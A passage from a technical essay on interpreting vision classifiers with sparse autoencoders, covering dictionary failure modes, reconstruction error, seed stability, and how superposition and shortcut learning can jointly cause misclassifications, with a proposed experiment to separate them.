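In the retrained SAEs, every silent match came from a pair of features stored in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 were one such pair, and a single item pointed along feature 1. The item's reading is about a when feature 1 is active at strength a, and about −a when feature 8 is active at that strength. The SAE sets negative readings to zero, so the item fires for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Better training only aligns the item more closely with the line the two features share.

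The item still worked for steering, which means deliberately changing the activations to see the effect. Pushing the activations in the direction opposite to the item raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A direction can therefore control an output even if its item fails to detect the feature. The wetland score for the mislabeled jay was evidence about steering, not about reading features from the activations.

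Bal chose the closest item regardless of sign, so the result doesn't show that no item fired for feature 8. Another item with a slightly worse match, or several items together, may have represented it. Repeating the search with only positive matches would settle this.

Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an old language model, using 83 concepts. The model's true features are unknown, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts met it, and the item for one of them never fired. With so few cases, the true rate of items that never fire could be anything from under 1% to about 58%. Bal did not run these tests on a vision model.

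### Splitting, absorption and merging

A dictionary can also divide features differently from how a person would. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several dictionary items. A bird's striped belly might activate one item for stripes and another for bellies. Removing only one of these items may not correct an error that the striped belly caused.

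In feature absorption, a general item fails to fire in some cases that a more specific item covers. For example, an SAE might have a "grass" item that fires on meadows but not on football pitches, because a "football pitch" item already accounts for the grass there. If grass caused an error on a picture of a pitch, removing the "grass" item would change nothing. According to Bal, earlier work on language models found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve this problem.

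Items can also merge concepts that usually occur together, which makes it harder to study shortcuts. For example, an SAE trained on Waterbirds might learn one item for both waterbirds and water. Removing that item would delete information about the bird as well as the background.

Even a useful feature can have the wrong label. Researchers usually label a feature by the image patches where it is most active, but attention can bring in information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the most active patches often just appear alongside whatever causes the feature to fire. One feature in CLIP seemed to detect an open mouth, but it fired only if eyes and a nose were also visible.

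### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE reconstructs the activations **h** only approximately, as **ĥ**, leaving a remainder **e** = **h** − **ĥ**. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on the vision model DINOv2, and even the most accurate left about 10% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

A wrong answer can depend on that 10%. Let **r** = **w**_c − **w**_y, the difference between the readouts of the wrong class c and the right class y. At the last layer, the wrong class's lead splits exactly into

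z_c − z_y = constant + Σ f_i (**r** · **d**_i) + **r** · **e**

Suppose a picture of a cow activates eight features at strength 1 and 20 others at strength 0.2, all nearly at right angles to each other. An SAE that can use only eight items recovers the strong features and drops the weak ones. The weak features make up 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 of the activation's squared length of 8.8, so the SAE still explains 91% of that squared length.

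The strong features put "cow" ahead of "camel" by 0.5. Each weak feature happens to overlap **r** by 0.15, which adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the score for "camel". Together, the 20 weak features add 0.6, so "camel" wins by 0.1. If those overlaps brought no benefit in training, this is an interference error, but no dictionary item shows it.

The SAE could even mislead a researcher about the cause. Suppose one of the strong features is "sand", which contributes 0.2 in favour of "camel". Removing that feature puts "cow" ahead again by 0.1, so the researcher might conclude that the classifier had relied on sand. The weak features contributed three times as much, but their contribution is entirely in the remainder, which the usual editing method adds back unchanged.

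The missing features are also likely to be rare, and rare features are the ones whose harmful overlaps most easily survive training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, most of them rare. Each type explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

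### Do repeated runs agree?

Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the dictionary items from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs, a common type, scored 0.54, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. In one comparison, the second most important item for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the other run.

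The archetypal SAE, a proposed solution, builds each item as a weighted average of typical activations. A relaxed version lets items move slightly away from those averages. It scored 0.93 and reconstructed the activations about as well as the TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the archetypal runs agreed perfectly before training because they all started from the same dictionary. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits and measured the distance between the two dictionaries after training.

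| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.068 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared starting dictionary was more stable than the archetypal one, so the shared start explains the agreement better than the archetypal design does. This test covered only one class of image, but in a language model, archetypal SAEs with different starting dictionaries also converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

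Items can be meaningful even when runs disagree on them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that in language models, items found in only one run are often interpretable. Each run may miss some real features.

Fel and colleagues also tested SAEs on collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. Ordinary SAEs correctly detected whether a given object was present 80% to 83% of the time, and archetypal SAEs about 94% to 96%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty, so the ordinary SAEs' results are weaker than they appear.

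Another of their tests measured how closely the best item for each class aligned with the classifier's readout. For a ResNet-50, the average was 0.23 to 0.33 with ordinary SAEs and around 0.6 with archetypal ones. A low value isn't necessarily a failure, because if a class score draws equally on ten features at right angles, an item that matches one of them perfectly has an alignment of 1/√10, or 0.32.

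### Trained against random

If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the score is weak evidence that the items are real features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) looked for items in DINOv2 that respond to a whole WordNet category, such as whales or warships, and to nothing else. Of 491,520 items, 479 had almost complete coverage of a category, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the original neurons. Trained SAEs therefore find structure that random directions miss, but only about one item in a thousand covered a category this well.

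Olson and colleagues also trained new linear classifiers on the SAE items. For DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 58.2% to 61.8%, while accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. For a ResNet, accuracy fell on all five test sets. These results show how much useful information the items keep, but not which items an existing classifier uses, because the researchers didn't edit any items in a classifier.

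Klotz and colleagues provide the best evidence that items in a vision SAE fire when they should. They used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping the rest of the picture the same. They had already matched up to three SAE items to each attribute using human annotations of real photographs. Their score is

(average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

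where "change" records whether the matched items switched on or off. Trained SAEs for CLIP scored clearly above zero, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero.

A closer match to the annotations didn't guarantee a better response to the edits. As Klotz and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries of TopK sparse autoencoders, the match improved up to 2,048 items, but the response peaked early and then dropped sharply. An item can match an attribute in ordinary photographs because of something that usually appears with that attribute.

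The results from language models are more discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values or let them change only a little. These SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). The SAEs that could change a little were not entirely random, though, since a vector that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still have up to 36% of its squared length in a learned direction.

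*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE, and the SAE's features still received interpretability scores similar to those from a trained model. The vision studies by Olson and colleagues and by Klotz and colleagues did not include a comparison with an untrained network.

There is also no agreed score for vision SAEs. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. Nearly all reconstructed at least 90% of the variation, but the measures of interpretability mostly disagreed. Flaws in the SAEs may partly explain this. The simplest type had about half its items active at once, which is too many to be considered sparse. Its measured overlap between items was also identical to four decimal places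 on all three datasets, which suggests that training had barely moved the items from their starting directions.

### What a successful edit establishes

Despite these problems, edits to SAE items have changed the predictions of vision models in sensible ways, as with the blue jay, the beach and the backgrounds in Waterbirds. An edit adds a known vector to the activations, and the network's response to that vector can be measured even if the dictionary is poor. If removing an item corrects a wrong answer, that item's direction contributed to the wrong answer for that picture, even if another run would produce different items or the item has the wrong name.

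The edit doesn't show that the direction is a single feature, that it was the largest contributor, or that the classifier learned to use it because it was helpful. Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat successful edits as proof that a dictionary is good, but they don't undermine the narrower conclusion about one direction and one picture.

Showing what a feature represents takes separate evidence. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that fired on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 also fired on Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.

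### Minimum checks

A claim that an SAE item caused a particular error needs at least the following:

1. Test the item's name on new pictures, including near misses, and report how often it fires with and without the cue.
2. Look for other items that fire on the same cue, and remove them together as well as separately.
3. Calculate **r** · **e** for the misclassified picture. If it is larger than the wrong class's lead, the error depends on something outside the dictionary. In earlier layers, where the score doesn't split exactly, replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the error remains.
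4. Remove the item and check that the answer becomes correct, not merely different. Removing unrelated items that change the activations by the same amount should not have this effect, and pictures the classifier already got right should stay right.
5. Repeat the analysis with SAEs that start from different random dictionaries, and with one whose directions stay random. The trained SAEs should correct the same errors even if their items differ, and the random one should do worse.
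6. Count how often the cue accompanied the predicted class in training, and measure the training loss with the overlap between the item and that class's readout deleted. These measurements help to tell a shortcut from interference.

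## How superposition and shortcuts can produce the same error together

When an error has only one cause, two tests can distinguish a shortcut from interference: counting how often the cue appeared with the class in training, and removing the overlap between their representations in the network. But an error may require both causes, because training can reward the use of a cue that the network also stores in superposition.

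Suppose a network labels an empty beach "camel". If training it on camels in varied places would have prevented the error, the error depended on the correlation between camels and sand in the original photographs. If training a wider network on those photographs would also have prevented it, the error depended on the shortage of dimensions too.

An error could depend on both superposition and shortcut learning in at least three ways. A narrow network may have room only for easy or common cues and drop the rarer one that defines the class. It may store a misleading cue close to the class feature because the two often appear together. Or a shortcut may leave the defining feature so weak that a little interference determines the prediction.

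### Which cues a network learns

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on synthetic pictures of colored, textured shapes. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented color much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture both did, they favored shape. This order matches how easily a linear readout can recover each cue from an untrained network. (Texture came last, so a preference for texture over shape isn't universal even among standard CNNs.)

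A network can also rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. In a second experiment, half of a small network's 32 binary inputs carried an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, which needs at least one hidden layer. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when the easy cue matched only 80% of the time.

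A shortage of dimensions is an unlikely reason for this preference, because the last hidden layer had 64 neurons, twice the number of inputs.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). They built inputs from two cues and made one more available by amplifying its signal. Networks with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons relied on the amplified cue more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear networks showed little of this bias.

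In their theory of two-layer ReLU networks, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a_i μ_i, where a_i is the strength of cue i's signal and μ_i measures how far apart the cue places the two classes. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The result rests on several approximations and predicts which cue the network prefers but not how strongly. The theory describes networks in the limit of very large width, so a network can prefer an available shortcut even when it has no shortage of neurons.

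Hermann and colleagues found similar behavior in a ResNet-18 trained on pictures from Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its color raised accuracy again.

### Does a narrow network drop the defining feature?

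Limited capacity does favor common features in toy networks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the network that compresses and recovers a list of features, with 10,000 features of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks stored some features and gave the others directions of almost zero length, even when all features were equally common. The width needed to store everything grew roughly as

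E ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For these values it comes to about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, the loss changed little as the network widened. Above it, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, where m is the width. When some features were more common than others, the network stored the common ones first.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale, with five features in two dimensions. When one feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and stored the other four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

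A layer with fewer dimensions than features could favor "sand" over "hump" if humps are visible in only a few camel photographs while sand is visible in most. The toy networks show that such a layer favors common features, but they don't test whether it favors easy ones, because they are trained to reproduce their inputs rather than classify them, and all their features are equally easy to read. Networks also prefer easy cues when they have plenty of room.

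Pruning, which sets many of a trained network's weights to zero, offers indirect evidence from real photographs. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that the images most affected by pruning a CelebA hair-color classifier disproportionately showed attributes rare in the dataset. According to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), removing 95% of the weights in such a classifier raised the rate of false "blond" answers by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for everyone else.

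Lost capacity therefore seems to hurt some groups more than others. But the extra errors don't seem to come from a stronger gender shortcut. Few blond people in CelebA are men, so a network that relied more on gender should call fewer men blond, whereas the pruned network called more men blond. If the percentages are relative increases, they may also look large for men because the unpruned network rarely called dark-haired men blond. Pruning is also only a rough substitute for a narrower layer, because it removes connections rather than dimensions.

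### When a cue and a class share a direction

Interference can help a network if the interfering features usually appear together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, so the experimenters knew every feature, and the features were correlated as they are in real language.

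The network recovered the word "Beatles" fairly well in ordinary passages but barely at all when it was the only word in the input. Related words, such as the band members' surnames, supplied much of the signal through their overlap with "Beatles". In 81% of the test passages containing the word, the network recovered it better with the other words present than without them.

A classifier that recognizes a cow partly from the grass would behave similarly. The overlap between its cow and grass features lowers the training error because cows and grass often appear together, but the classifier fails when a cow stands on a beach. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer aligns properly with the signal when the test data have different correlations from the training data, though they don't measure the errors this causes.

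In their network, a ReLU and a negative bias removed most false readings when related words appeared without "Beatles", but a classifier's readout has no such filter.

The toy models described earlier tended to store correlated features at right angles, which seems to conflict with this account, but the arrangement depended mostly on how many features had to share the available dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found the members of each correlated pair at right angles when a model stored two pairs in two dimensions, but side by side when it stored three. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually merged into a single direction.

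A small calculation shows why correlation can reverse the best arrangement. Suppose a layer has one dimension left for "hump" and "sand", each either present or absent. Each appears in a share p of pictures, and when one appears, the other does too with probability c. The network has two simple options:

- It can store them in opposite directions and read them through a ReLU. Both readings are exact unless the features appear together, in which case they cancel and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2pc.
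- It can merge them and read each as half their sum. Both readings are exact when the features appear together. When only one appears, each reading is off by 0.5. The expected squared error is p(1 − c).

Merging two features into one direction gives a lower error than storing them in opposite directions when c, the probability that one feature is present given that the other is, is above 1/3. Suppose each feature is present in a proportion p = 5% of images. If the features are independent, c is also 5%, and opposite directions give an error of 0.005 while merging gives 0.0475. If c is 95%, opposite directions give an error of 0.095 and merging gives 0.0025.

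After the network merges the two features, a beach without a camel gives a "hump" reading of 0.5. The network could store the features separately if it had a second dimension, and it would not have merged them without the correlation. Any resulting mistake counts as a feature-reliance error because the overlap lowers the training loss, even though extra width could still remove the mistake.

Prieto and colleagues found that such overlaps shrank as the layer widened, at different rates for different words. The directions for the months of the year were nearly perpendicular at a width where those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly pattern. Weight decay brought overlaps back at a fixed width, because sharing directions lets a network recover correlated features with smaller weights.

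It is unclear how far this applies to image classifiers. These toy networks lose accuracy if they drop either feature, whereas a classifier doesn't have to reproduce the background. On Waterbirds, a refitted readout classified the birds well, so their features can't have merged completely with the background. A layer as wide as ResNet-50's last one also has little need to merge features when it only has to separate two classes.

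### A defining feature too weak to withstand interference

A network can compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for little of the variation in its hidden layers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to compute two features of a string of binary inputs: the value of a single input, and whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the first, easier feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Among equally difficult features, those present in 10% of the data also accounted for less variation than those present in half of it.

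The researchers then pushed the activations along each feature's direction. Changing the answer took a much smaller push for the hard feature than for the easy one. Interference also pushes the activations, so it should be more likely to change the answer for the hard feature, although this experiment didn't measure naturally occurring interference.

A shortcut could make the problem worse because the network can predict the label without strengthening the defining feature. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two cues predicted the label equally well, a readout sometimes recovered the neglected cue less accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one, though usually better than chance.

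Suppose the defining feature gives the right class a lead of 1, and interference adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Interference then reverses the lead in fewer than one picture in a million. If the network learned to rely on a shortcut in training, the defining feature might give a lead of only 0.3, which interference reverses in about 7% of the pictures where the shortcut cue is missing. Giving this network four times as many dimensions, with the same number of active features, lowers the standard deviation to 0.1 and the error rate to about 0.1%. Nearly all of these errors can therefore be prevented by either removing the shortcut or reducing the crowding.

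Plain gray backgrounds can test for this kind of error because, unlike the usual shortcut error, it occurs even when nothing in the background suggests the wrong class. The Waterbirds networks described earlier recognized birds on gray about equally well, regardless of how closely the backgrounds had matched the birds in training. This mechanism can therefore explain very little of the error in that setting, at least for networks pretrained on ImageNet, as these were.

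It is also hard to predict which feature will be weak. Lampinen and colleagues found that plain CNNs represented color most strongly, as expected. But ResNets often represented shape most strongly, although they learned it more slowly than color. In their simple networks, depth increased the gap between easy and hard features, but width had little effect.

### Does a joint account explain anything?

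An account that allows shortcuts, interference or any mixture of the two could fit every possible error, so it explains nothing if its defenders choose the cause after seeing the result. For example, they could attribute a wider network's improvement to reduced interference, or attribute a lack of improvement to the shortcut.

If superposition and a shortcut cause an error together, removing either one should correct it, which would not be expected if only one of them were the cause. Researchers can test this by removing each one separately and counting the errors that disappear. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on a test set. Removing the shortcut's correlation from the training data corrects 90 of them, and removing the superposition corrects 60. These add up to 150, so at least 50 errors needed both causes. Shares of blame therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and a study that forces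 them to will hide the joint errors.

If almost no errors disappear under both interventions, the joint account is wrong for that network. Because retraining changes some answers by chance, the comparison should use each image's average error over many random seeds.

Nobody seems to have measured how much superposition and shortcuts each contribute to ordinary classification errors. Shi and colleagues note a similar gap for polysemantic neurons: researchers have proposed several causes but haven't measured how much each contributes in a trained network. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability where capacity is tight and a secondary cause elsewhere. An experiment that varies capacity and correlation together could test whether the same is true of ordinary errors.

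### Crossing correlation with width

An experimenter could paste 20 kinds of animal onto 20 kinds of background, then train networks of several widths at each of several strengths of correlation between animal and background. In the uncorrelated condition, each background appears equally often with every animal, so it doesn't help the network identify the animal. The number of pictures and the size of the backgrounds should be the same for every network.

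Most of the correlation strengths should be above 75%, judging by the readouts that Park and colleagues trained on frozen networks. When the artificial pattern matched the label 75% of the time, the readouts' accuracy on conflicting pictures was still 44.9%. It collapsed only when the match was perfect.

The classes should be equally common. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a Waterbirds experiment in which landbirds greatly outnumbered waterbirds, and this imbalance itself acted as a shortcut. The paper also reports that a cue becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises, so even a careful design can't vary a cue's predictivity while holding its availability completely fixed.

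The most direct way to vary width is to change the size of a narrow layer just before the readout, with some settings below 20 dimensions and some well above. A second set of networks should vary the width of every layer, since crowding may occur in earlier layers. Depth should stay fixed because it affects shortcut bias.

The experimenter also has to measure the overlap between animals and backgrounds, and a sparse autoencoder is a poor tool for this. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an autoencoder restricted to too few active items mixes correlated features, even when their true directions are at right angles. The measured overlap could therefore rise with the correlation even if the network hadn't changed. The superposition measure used by Bereska and colleagues has a related problem, because it assumes that features contribute independently.

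A simpler method works for pictures made by pasting animals onto backgrounds. The experimenter can show the network each animal on the same two backgrounds and average the change in the network's activations over many animals. This average estimates the direction that separates the two backgrounds. Swapping the animals while keeping the background fixed estimates the directions that separate the animals.

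The table shows what each account predicts for pictures whose background belongs to another class. **All the numbers are invented.** The first four columns give error rates in percent. The last column gives the effect of correlation in narrow networks minus its effect in wide ones.

| | Narrow, uncorrelated | Narrow, correlated | Wide, uncorrelated | Wide, correlated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
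| Pure interference | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pure reliance | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Both, acting separately | 15 | 40 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Both, acting together | 7 | 40 | 5 | 12 | 26 |

These patterns assume that the wide networks are less crowded, which the experimenter must check. Error rates can also create an apparent interaction. In the third row, correlation multiplies the odds of an error by about eight in wide networks. If it did the same in narrow networks, their error rate would rise from 15% to 59%, and the last column would show 19 even though neither cause had changed the other's effect. The experimenter should therefore also compare how far the right class's score exceeds the wrong class's, because individual features contribute additively to that difference.

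The lead also helps show how the two causes combined. If narrow networks trained on correlated data drop the defining feature, even a refitted readout can't identify the animal. If they merge the feature with the background, changing the background changes the readout's value for the animal, and this effect shrinks as the networks get wider. If the feature is merely weak, the average lead is small at every width, and added width only reduces the random variation around it.

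Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiments come close to this design, but the interaction they found between width and correlation is the opposite of what a joint effect of crowding and correlation would produce. Extra width raised worst-group error when the groups were imbalanced, but not after the researchers balanced them. Memorization may explain this result, and it could also hide a joint effect. Balancing also discarded most of the training images, so the comparison changed both the correlation and the amount of data.
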